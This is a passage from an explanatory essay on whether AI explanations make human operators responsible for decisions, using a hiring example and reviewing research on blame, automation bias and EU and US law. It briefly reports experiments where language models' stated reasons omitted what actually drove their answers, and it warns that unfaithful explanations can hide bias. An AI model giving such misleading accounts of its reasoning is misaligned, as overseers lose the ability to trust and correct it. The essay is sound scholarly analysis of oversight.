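They disagree about 380 applicants, and the system is right about 240 of these, or 63%. Herbert therefore has a reason to side with it, even though he knows nothing about how it works.

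Baum and colleagues accept that a track record can sometimes help, but reply that it doesn't if both records are equally good, and that a record may be hard to establish for a task like finding the best applicant. This reply is strong in hiring, because a company never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

But even if neither side is clearly right, Herbert's choice doesn't have to be arbitrary, because the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Keeping April on the shortlist might mean one more interview, while dropping her might mean losing the best candidate. With the figures above, Herbert should keep her if wrongly dropping her would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as wrongly keeping her, even though the system is probably right. People often have to act without knowing which expert to believe, and they can be responsible for how they deal with that uncertainty.

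The claim that agreement makes the advice pointless also seems too strong. Herbert and the system agree about 620 applicants and are right about 560 of them, or 90%. The agreement doesn't change his decisions, but he can infer from it that these cases need less of his time than the others. That inference would be weaker if he and the system had the same biases.

The probability that a particular prediction is correct would be more useful than the system's average track record. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* points out that this probability informs people directly, whereas feature scores can help only indirectly. But Herbert could not tell from either the probability or the track record that he was discriminating. A system that is correct for 80% of applicants could make most of its mistakes about Black women. Baum and colleagues' first argument for explanations is therefore stronger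 than their dilemma.

### How a machine could have reasons

Baum and colleagues think Herbert needs a reason explanation, because people normally settle disagreements by comparing reasons. Philosophers distinguish *normative reasons*, which are facts that count for or against an action, from *motivating reasons*, which are the considerations someone acts on. For example, a person might eat spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron. This is false, but it is still her motivating reason. Herbert needs to know the system's motivating reasons to find out whether it has made a mistake.

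Baum and colleagues use "reasons" loosely, to mean information that plays a certain role in producing the recommendation. Software can have reasons in this sense without being aware of anything.

A reason explanation could show Herbert that the system's advice relies on a fact he disputes. If the reason is that April has less work experience than the others, he can check her file. He may also accept the facts but disagree with what the system infers from them. In one version of the story, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, so the system no longer counts her Yale degree in her favour and treats the bribe as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who has low morals, thinks someone from such a rich and well-connected family would be an asset. Once he knows how the system treated the bribe, he can reject its advice or change his mind, and he is responsible for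 the decision either way.

Other kinds of explanation would make this harder. Herbert might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April if her mother hadn't bribed the university. Baum and colleagues point out that he still couldn't tell whether the bribe counted against April or only cancelled the benefit of her degree.

A feature attribution can have the same problem. Suppose a Yale degree is normally worth ten points, and the bribe cancels those ten and takes another six off April's score. If the display shows "bribe: −16", Herbert can't separate the part he agrees with from the part he doesn't.

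Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that current explanation methods can't give reasons in this sense. On one view of motivating reasons, a person who acts for a reason has an attitude about what counts in favour of her action, and it is unclear how anything inside an opaque model could be such an attitude. On another view, a reason explanation shows a decision in a good light from the decision-maker's perspective, so whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer questions about why a consideration matters. If Herbert asks why an employment gap counts against someone, he can't get an answer from a list of scores. Graff warns that calling these outputs "reasons" may create false expectations and lead people to over-rely on the system.

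Others are more willing to credit machines with reasons. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, argue for this from how well AI systems work for their users. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that an AI system can be credited with reasons if it can give and ask for them. Language models can at least appear to do this, since Herbert could ask one why the gap matters and get a sensible reply. But the experiments with hints found that such a reply may leave out what changed the model's answer.

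Baum and colleagues' first argument doesn't depend much on who is right. To know he is discriminating, Herbert only has to learn that April's race lowered her score, which is a fact about cause and effect. Graff's objection is more serious for disagreements like the one about the bribe, where Herbert has to understand why the system treats something as important.

### When the explanation leaves out the real cause

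By Baum and colleagues' definition, a reason explanation must cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation, but it doesn't have to be completely faithful. A simpler model could supply the reasons if it gave more or less the same recommendations for similar applicants. They note that people also simplify when they explain their own actions.

Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* similarly argues that it is broadly right to put interpretability ahead of completeness, and even realism. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that approximate explanations can help doctors justify decisions they made with AI.

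Some omissions from an explanation matter more than others. Suppose the system marks April down because of her postcode, but the display mentions only that she has less management experience than the other applicants. Herbert checks her file, finds that this is true and rejects her. He has a better excuse than he would have without an explanation, because he looked for a good reason and found one. By Baum and colleagues' standard, he still isn't responsible for discriminating.

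But the company appears to have done everything right, because a person made the decision and the system explained its advice. If April complains, the company can name the manager who rejected her and give a respectable reason. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025) warns that explanations can create such an "illusion of accountability", because nobody properly examines the true reasons.

Herbert can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, so somebody has to test the software for him. So even if Baum and colleagues are right that developers and managers often can't foresee a particular biased recommendation, those people still have a duty to make sure that Herbert's explanations don't hide one.

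### Whether being able to know is enough for blame

Herbert meets the knowledge condition if he is in a position to know that he is discriminating, even if he doesn't realise it. People usually think about carelessness this way. A driver who reverses without looking can't excuse herself by saying she didn't see the child behind her car.

However, being in a position to know could mean either that Herbert had all the clues he needed or that a careful person in his job would have understood them. Only the second seems enough to justify blaming him. An explanation can give Herbert all the clues without making it reasonable to expect him to put them together.

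The used-car and tutoring experiments suggest that this difference matters, since most people who saw an explanation of wrong advice still followed it. Whether such people deserve blame depends on why they missed the error. If Herbert has plenty of time and doesn't bother to read the explanation, the fault is his. If he has half a minute for each application, the fault lies mainly with whoever set his workload. And if he reads the explanation carefully but doesn't know that April's postcode is in a mostly Black neighbourhood, he seems hardly more blameworthy than he would be without the explanation.

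How often other people miss an error is some evidence of whether it is fair to expect someone to catch it. If nine out of ten careful managers would overlook the pattern in April's explanation, it is hard to blame Herbert for overlooking it too. But if most managers missed it because they were lazy, they might all be at fault.

High failure rates also make it easier to hold the company responsible. Its managers may not have been able to foresee that the system would wrong April. But they could have foreseen that Herbert would miss many errors, because researchers have repeatedly found this. If he is their only safeguard, they can't easily claim they did everything they could. An explanation might therefore make Herbert look responsible for the decision while much of the responsibility remains with the people who designed his job.

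It also isn't obvious that Herbert is innocent when he has no explanation. In the disagreement case, he knows that systems like this one can have hidden bugs or biases. *Ai, decisions, and the reasons to believe* (Babushkina, 2025) argues that people who make decisions responsibly with AI have an obligation to evaluate their reasons, and connects these with reasons to believe the AI. If Herbert had no good reason to believe the system, he could be to blame for following it. But its accreditation gives him one reason, and some philosophers think good evidence of reliability is all he needs.

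### The view that reliability is enough

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, discuss a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that doctors can be justified in believing the system's results if it is reliably correct, even if nobody can follow how it reaches them. They call this view *computational reliabilism*.

The evidence for reliability comes mostly from outside the system. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results don't merely reflect a poor modeling choice. They can also review the system's past successes and failures, and ask experts to assess it.

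Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace such evidence. A post hoc explanation usually comes from a second algorithm, and the doctor has to trust that it describes the first one correctly. If the second algorithm is also opaque, explaining it would require a third. The doctor therefore needs independent evidence that the explanation is reliable. This objection doesn't apply to models simple enough to read directly, but it does apply to most explanations that researchers have tested.

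They also deny that doctors must understand a system to be responsible for using it. Doctors don't fully understand how MRI scanners work, but they understand enough to be responsible for operating them, including for mistakes the machines cause. The comparison is less convincing for Herbert, because a scanner produces an image for the doctor to interpret, whereas Herbert's system directly answers the question he is supposed to decide.

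Buijsman describes two other philosophers who take a similar view, Alex John London and Maya Krishnan. London points out that doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they work, and asks why AI should meet a higher standard. If doctors choose a less accurate system because they can understand it, some patients may go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests.

Some authors have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate one, and that this gives designers a reason to care about interpretability. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the preference is good for patients.

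Krishnan's argument applies more directly to April's case. She thinks that people can find discrimination by comparing a system's results for different groups, and can often correct it, without understanding how the system works. In the earlier figures, the system rejected 30 qualified Black women. It would have rejected 10 if it had rejected them as rarely as qualified white women, so about 20 of the rejections seem to be due to its unequal treatment. If Herbert knew these figures, he would not need an explanation of a Black woman's case to know that rejecting her on the system's advice carried a serious risk of discrimination.

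Statistics can therefore do part of what Baum and colleagues expect explanations to do. They can't show which individual rejections were unfair, and they are useless if nobody compares the right groups. But with statistics, Herbert doesn't have to spot the bias in a single file, which people seem to be bad at.

Durán and Jongsma think that even when a system is reliable, a doctor should decide what to do rather than simply follow its recommendation. Suppose a system detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Even if the prediction is trustworthy, doctors who put safety first could respond differently. One might give antibiotics immediately, and another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

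In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that even this separation is hard to maintain. A system that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. The doctor and the patient can't discuss these assumptions if they can't see them.

Véliz and colleagues also point out that a reliable system may not stay reliable. They imagine one that has learned to diagnose serious cancer more readily in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the system may then overestimate how serious these patients' cancers are, and some of them may have unnecessary operations. Aspirin, which doctors used long before anyone understood it, doesn't have this problem because the way it works doesn't change. Véliz and colleagues think that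 only randomised trials, rather than the usual signs of reliability, would reveal the overtreatment. An explanation that mentioned the postcode might also help, if the doctor happened to know that the factory had closed.

There is also a dispute about whether reliability is enough for knowledge. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that doctors who use opaque AI when the stakes are high don't know that its results are correct. They assume that knowledge requires safety, which roughly means that the belief couldn't easily have been false. If they are right, a doctor could have good reason to trust a system and still not know that its result is correct. But people often have to act without knowing, so this doesn't show that she would be wrong to follow the advice.

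### From accurate AI to good decisions

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. He objects that the final decision is what affects patients and applicants, and an accurate system doesn't guarantee an accurate decision when a person has to act on its output. Grote takes a similar approach in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it makes a system less likely to work in new settings or leads doctors to make worse decisions with it.

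The hotel-review experiment doesn't support Buijsman's point. He says people in it failed to benefit from an AI that was right 86% of the time, but the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right only half the time, so people who kept their own answers weren't ignoring much more accurate advice. The meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues are better evidence, since they found that people working with AI did worse on average than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

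This shows that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that feature scores and counterfactual explanations have made little or no difference to people's decisions. He notes that they didn't help people predict the system's outputs either, and suggests that they failed to make the system understandable. On this view, we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would achieve. That may be right, but it makes his claim hard to test, and a company has to choose from the explanations that exist.

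He also describes an experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more than those who also got explanations, and kept relying on it when it became less accurate. This is encouraging, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people accept more answers, including wrong ones.

Buijsman's other argument from outcomes is that explanations help people correct mistakes later. April can point out an error in the data if she knows what data the company used, but to challenge the reasoning she has to know what it was. Developers may also need to know why a system fails before they can repair it. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess, but the causes of many errors are harder to find. Buijsman admits that hopes for targeted repairs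 may be partly "wishful thinking", because developers have few ways to correct a specific fault in a neural network apart from retraining it.

He also thinks that explanations matter for reasons besides outcomes. People want to be able to present their case, challenge a decision and plan their lives around rules they understand. These interests would give April a claim to an explanation even if explanations didn't improve hiring decisions.

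### Explaining the decision instead of the AI

Buijsman argues that people must be able to explain the final decision. They can do this without understanding the AI, provided that the AI doesn't give them a ready-made answer to check. He therefore doesn't conclude that organisations should stop using opaque AI.

One of his examples is a system that helps doctors who suspect sepsis. It suggests diagnoses to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results, which she understands and can explain to the patient.

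In a Swedish breast cancer screening study, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient had further tests. The screening took less of the radiologists' time and detected more cases. The AI didn't influence the radiologist's judgement or make the final diagnosis.

In the third example, a health insurer automatically pays any claim that an AI scores highly enough. An employee assesses the other claims without AI advice and approves many of them. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get an explanation from the person who rejected it.

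These arrangements avoid Baum and colleagues' dilemma. The radiologist never has to decide whether to trust the AI over her own judgement, because the patient gets more tests if either she or the AI flags something suspicious. The insurance employee has no recommendation to agree or disagree with. Like Miller's evaluative AI, these arrangements let the person reach her own conclusion, but they don't depend on her interpreting an explanation correctly.

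These designs don't remove the AI's influence completely. If the sepsis system never suggests the right test, the doctor may reach the wrong diagnosis for reasons she can explain. Buijsman acknowledges that the design depends on doctors remaining able to judge which tests a patient needs. The insurance employee may guess that the claims on her desk are the ones with low scores and treat them more suspiciously.

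Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system led to better decisions in practice than a less accurate but explainable process, there would be no reason to reject it based on outcomes alone. His proposal is therefore strongest where people add little by checking the AI's answers, or where the people affected by a decision have a strong claim to know why it was made.

Hiring meets both conditions, but the insurer's solution is hard to apply to it. Suppose Herbert's company automatically invited the highest-scoring applicants and had him read the other applications without seeing their ranks. He could reject April only for reasons of his own, which he could explain to her. But the insurer can pay one valid claim without turning down another, whereas a company has a limited number of interviews. If the system gave most of them to other people because of a bias against Black women, April might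 lose her chance before Herbert opened her file. To prevent this, he would have to compare her with the applicants the system had already invited, which would use up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

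## Blame, felt responsibility and legal duties

Suppose April finds out that Herbert's system marked her down because of her race, and a newspaper reports the story. Herbert's responsibility for the discrimination depends on what he could have known and controlled. This is separate from whether readers, colleagues or a court blame him, and from how responsible he felt when he rejected her. He might lose his job over a bias he had no way of seeing. Or he might have had enough information to notice the bias, but not looked closely because he thought of the decision as the system's.

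An explanation could change one of these without changing the others. For example, it might make Herbert look more blameworthy without giving him more control. To study blame, researchers tell people about a harm and ask whom they blame for it. To study felt responsibility, they ask the people who made the decisions how responsible they feel.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the companies behind it, at the operator's expense.

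One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had lost the power that held it open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had reduced the emergency cooling because they misunderstood what was happening. Like an unfaithful explanation, the light seemed to show one thing but actually showed another.

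The Uber crash in Arizona is a less clear case of a moral crumple zone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company wasn't criminally liable, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some blame. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, and she may have received more blame than she deserved.

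An explanation could make this problem better or worse. If it lets the recruiter catch an error she would otherwise have missed, it gives her some of the control that would make blame fair. If it doesn't, the company can still point out that she saw the system's reasons and approved the result.

### How explanations might misdirect blame

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that explanations could direct blame at the wrong parties. They mainly discuss systems that make decisions themselves and explain them afterwards.

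Their first worry is that people will blame the system. On one philosophical account, we blame people in response to the reasons they acted on. A system that gives reasons for rejecting an applicant seems to act for reasons, so people may treat it like a person. They may also think a system is more capable if it can explain itself, and expect more of it. But a system can't suffer punishment or pay compensation, and if people direct their anger at it, the developers may escape blame.

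Lima and colleagues also worry that people will blame the person harmed by the decision. Supporters of counterfactual explanations say they give people more control, because someone who learns what would have changed the result can do better next time. Lima and colleagues reply that this control is often an illusion. If a bank's system tells a man that he would have got the loan with more collateral, he may have no way to get it. The applicant who took parental leave can't go back and work through it. Yet such explanations suggest that the result was up to the applicant.

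The same problem could arise in court. Under US employment law, someone who alleges intentional discrimination must prove it. An employer could argue that its explanations gave applicants what they needed to prove it, even though applicants can't examine the system or control what the explanations include.

Developers decide what an explanation contains, so they could exploit these mistakes. They could describe the system as though it had decided for itself, or emphasise what the applicant should have done differently. Lima and colleagues therefore prefer models that are simple enough to read directly, because these draw attention to the developers' choices. They also want firm regulation rather than voluntary promises. They say little about operators, but note that people who use a system may absorb blame from its designers because they are close to the harmful decision. Elish raises the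 same concern.

### Three experiments on blame

These claims are about how people will react, so experiments can test them. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) did so in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, using three studies with 1,153 Americans in total.

In the first study, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whom an AI system had rejected for a job. Some read no explanation, some read that she lacked the necessary experience, and others read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. All of them then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI, its developer and the company that used it deserved.

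The other two studies, with 406 and 538 people, used a hospital scenario. An AI system decided that Taylor wasn't an urgent case, and after an eight-hour wait she either received medication or died. The explanation again varied, and in the last study some participants read that the system had based its decision on race rather than gender.

An ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed anyone. A discriminatory explanation changed it, but not in the way the 2022 argument would suggest. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in blame each factor accounted for.

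| Factor | Blame on AI | Blame on developer | Blame on company or hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of explanation, hiring study | 1% (not significant) | 17% | 8% |
| Type of explanation, first hospital study | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Type of explanation, second hospital study | 0% (not significant) | 7% | 1% |
| Whether the patient died, first hospital study | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Whether the patient died, second hospital study | 4% | 3% | 8% |

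People who read a discriminatory explanation blamed the developer much more and the company or hospital somewhat more, but their blame of the AI hardly changed. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it seems to control. Developers decide how a system works, and a hospital decides whether to use it on patients.

The researchers sorted the reasons people gave for their ratings. People who stressed the machine's own role blamed its developer slightly more than others did. This counts against the idea that the AI serves as a scapegoat for its developer, though it is only a correlation. The best predictor of blame for the AI was whether people thought blaming a machine made sense at all. Of 993 people whose reasons the researchers could classify, 174 rejected the idea.

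These studies give little support to the fear that explanations will make people blame the machine. But they can't show how explanations affect the blame placed on a human operator, because the AI made each decision and the "user" was an organisation. If Herbert had approved Taylor's rejection after reading that the system had marked her down for being a woman, people might well have blamed him more than the developer. Lima and colleagues expect blame to shift towards users when people work with AI. They also cite an early study in which users were blamed less when the machine explained its mistake.

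The discriminatory explanations were also unusually blunt. A real display would be more likely to list a postcode or an employment gap, and readers would have to work out that something was wrong. These experiments show that people react to discrimination once they recognise it, but they don't show that an ordinary feature attribution would help people recognise it.

### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

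Some experiments do include a professional who makes the final decision. Most of them concern doctors, because a patient who suffers harm may sue.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants were most lenient towards a doctor who gave the standard treatment on the AI's advice. They were less lenient towards one who gave it against the AI's advice. They therefore seem to have regarded following the AI as somewhat reasonable in itself.

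In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), about 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or cancer. The researchers varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. The table shows how many people sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
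|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong in 1% of the cases it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

People sided most often against radiologists who had rejected a correct warning from the AI. The share siding against them was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for cancer than the share siding against radiologists who had no AI. People sided against radiologists who had agreed with the AI's mistake about as often as against those who had no AI.

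A radiologist who overrides an AI warning risks a jury hearing that she did so if the warning was right. If she follows a false alarm, the patient usually has only an unnecessary test. She therefore has a legal reason to follow warnings she doubts, even though she is supposed to catch the AI's errors. This caution may be good for patients when the disease is dangerous and a further test is cheap. But the tool also makes it legally risky for her to use the independent judgement the hospital may want from her.

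Information about errors weakened the effect. When people learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, support for the patient with the brain bleed fell by 24 points, to below the level without AI. In the cancer case, support fell by only about six points, which could have been due to chance. An error rate, unlike a heatmap of one scan, can show a jury that disagreeing with the AI was reasonable.

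None of these participants saw the kind of explanation the AI might give a doctor, so the studies don't show how one would affect blame. An explanation could make the radiologist's override look more reckless if it showed exactly where the bleed was. It could also help her if she can show that the AI had highlighted something irrelevant. The participants also judged alone from a short text, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another. Many lawsuits end before trial.

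### How responsible operators feel

Operators may put less effort into checking a decision if they regard it as partly the AI's. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) suspected that explanations could encourage this attitude. An explanation shows what led to a recommendation, so the system may seem more like a colleague who made the decision than like a tool.

Researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their first answer after seeing the AI's. A group of 102 also saw feature attributions based on Shapley values. The model was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered the data for some cars so that it was right only half the time. Participants never learned which answers were correct. At the end, they rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent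 the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to one another and to mistakes. A "wrong switch" means that someone changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Seeing explanations → finding the AI transparent | 0.192 |
| Finding the AI transparent → holding it responsible | 0.664 |
| Finding the AI transparent → trusting its competence | 0.796 |
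| Holding the AI responsible → wrong switches | 0.327 |
| Trusting its competence → wrong switches | 0.265 |
| Finding the AI transparent → wrong switches, directly | −0.255 |

The direct link is negative. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer wrong switches. This is what designers hope for. But people who found it transparent also tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible, and both of these went with more wrong switches. Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives the overall link:

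(0.664 × 0.327) + (0.796 × 0.265) − 0.255 ≈ 0.17

The harmful paths outweigh the helpful one. The overall link with switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one was almost the same (0.174). As in most of the other experiments, people who liked the explanation followed more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations might plausibly weaken an operator's sense of responsibility in this way, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers randomly varied only whether people saw explanations. Seeing them had a correlation of 0.105 with wrong switches, which amounts to about 0.3 extra wrong switches per person over the twelve cars, and a correlation of 0.100 with holding the AI responsible. With 200 people, correlations this small could easily be due to chance. The strong correlations are between ratings that the same people gave in the same survey.

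People gave their ratings after making all their decisions, which also allows another interpretation. Someone who had often followed the AI might then say that the outcome was its responsibility, because it largely was. In that case, following the AI led to the rating rather than the other way round.

It also isn't clear that these people felt less responsible. One survey statement was that the outcome was the AI's "responsibility (contribution)". A person could agree with this and still feel fully responsible for her own decision, as Kiener's account of shared answerability would allow. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to vary how responsible people feel and see whether this changes how many errors they catch.

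To do that, Matschak and colleagues suggest that the display could remind people that the final decision is theirs, or require them to justify giving up their first answer. They cite older research that found people think more carefully when they expect to have to justify a judgement. But the experiment didn't test either idea. A reminder could also make the recruiter a moral crumple zone if the company adds a sentence about her authority to the screen but still gives her half a minute for each file.

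### The EU's AI Act

Some legal duties to explain are meant to help the operator judge the advice, and others to help the person affected challenge the decision.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules of both kinds for systems it classes as high-risk. These include hiring and credit-scoring systems, and AI in many medical devices. Article 13 requires the developer, or "provider", to make the system clear enough for the organisation using it, or "deployer", to interpret its output properly. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. The article doesn't expressly require an explanation of every recommendation.

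Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also allow them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Much of this resembles meaningful human control.

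None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for hiring systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to comply.

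The high-risk rules will apply to a hiring system put on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the same system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline. The recruiter's company could therefore keep using its present system for years without having to meet Article 14.

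The new regulation also relaxed the rules on training. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to support that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Baum and colleagues thought that someone might be at fault for putting Herbert in his job without telling him that a postcode can stand in for race. Under the revised rule, his company could meet its training duty even if he didn't know this.

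Another change is that the regulation allows both developers and deployers to use sensitive data, such as data on race, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could make bias easier to find where developers lack data on who belongs to which group. However, the permission explicitly creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias.

### The right of the person affected

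Article 86 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people like April a right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

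The right applies even when the AI didn't decide alone, so April can use it although Herbert made the final choice. The explanation is meant to cover the decision as well as the AI's role. Suppose the recruiter tells the applicant in 71st place that the system ranked him low and that she saw no reason to disagree. She has described the AI's role but hardly the main elements of the decision, since she hasn't mentioned the employment gap. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which the recruiter's answer would not do.

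It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. It appears in Chapter IX of the Act, among the remedies (European Commission, *Article 86*, text as of July 2026). The new regulation didn't postpone this article, so the right should have applied since August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that there are no high-risk systems until then.

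EU data protection law already gives people a similar right, although it covers fewer decisions. The Court of Justice ruled on it in February 2025 in a case from Austria, C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. She wanted to know how the check worked.

The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, nor would a complicated formula, which she couldn't understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Lima and colleagues fear may make people seem responsible for their own rejection.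 If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, the court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The right may therefore still apply when an operator, such as a recruiter rejecting applicants, approves each decision but almost always follows the score. How often she overrides the system could then matter legally as well as practically.

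### Compensation for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes it easier for some people to get compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for a defect even if they weren't careless.

A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody outside the company knows how the product works. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

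The directive also offers some protection against moral crumple zones. Suppose a faulty AI system misses a tumour and a careless radiologist misses it too. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the radiologist's mistake, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The radiologist may still face a separate claim for negligence.

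But the directive wouldn't help April. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. Discrimination alone isn't enough for a claim, so she would have to rely on discrimination law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that someone's fault had led to harm involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Credit and hiring in the United States

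The United States has required explanations of some decisions for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant credit must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The law therefore requires a kind of faithfulness, since a lender can't give a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of employment" might be a sufficient reason, even if the applicant had assumed that a long time in one job would help her.

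New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, instead requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares the tool's outcomes for people of each sex, each race and combinations of the two. Such an audit could reveal the hidden bias against Black women in the earlier hiring example.

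The law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. The city's rules define this roughly as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that describes the score as one factor among many may not need an audit, even if its recruiters follow the score nearly every time.

| Law | Who must give what to whom | When it applies | Must anyone prove that oversight catches errors? |
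|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider gives deployer instructions and information on limitations | December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider gives overseers the means to understand and override the system | December 2027 or August 2028 | Disputed; oversight must be "effective" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer explains the decision and the AI's role to the person affected | Unclear; August 2026 or December 2027 | No |
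| EU data protection law | Company explains to the person how it used her data | Now | No |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer gives evidence to the claimant if a court orders it | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No |
| US credit law | Lender gives the applicant its main reasons | Now | No |
| New York City hiring law | Employer publishes a summary of a bias audit | Now | No; the audit tests the tool, not the recruiter |

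### Proving that oversight works

Article 14 comes closest to requiring evidence that operators catch errors, but it doesn't set a minimum rate or a method of measurement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) rejects a lenient reading of the duty to make people aware of automation bias, under which a suitable design and a warning in the instructions would be enough. It rejects this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The requirement means little if nobody checks whether a warning has made people more aware of the bias.

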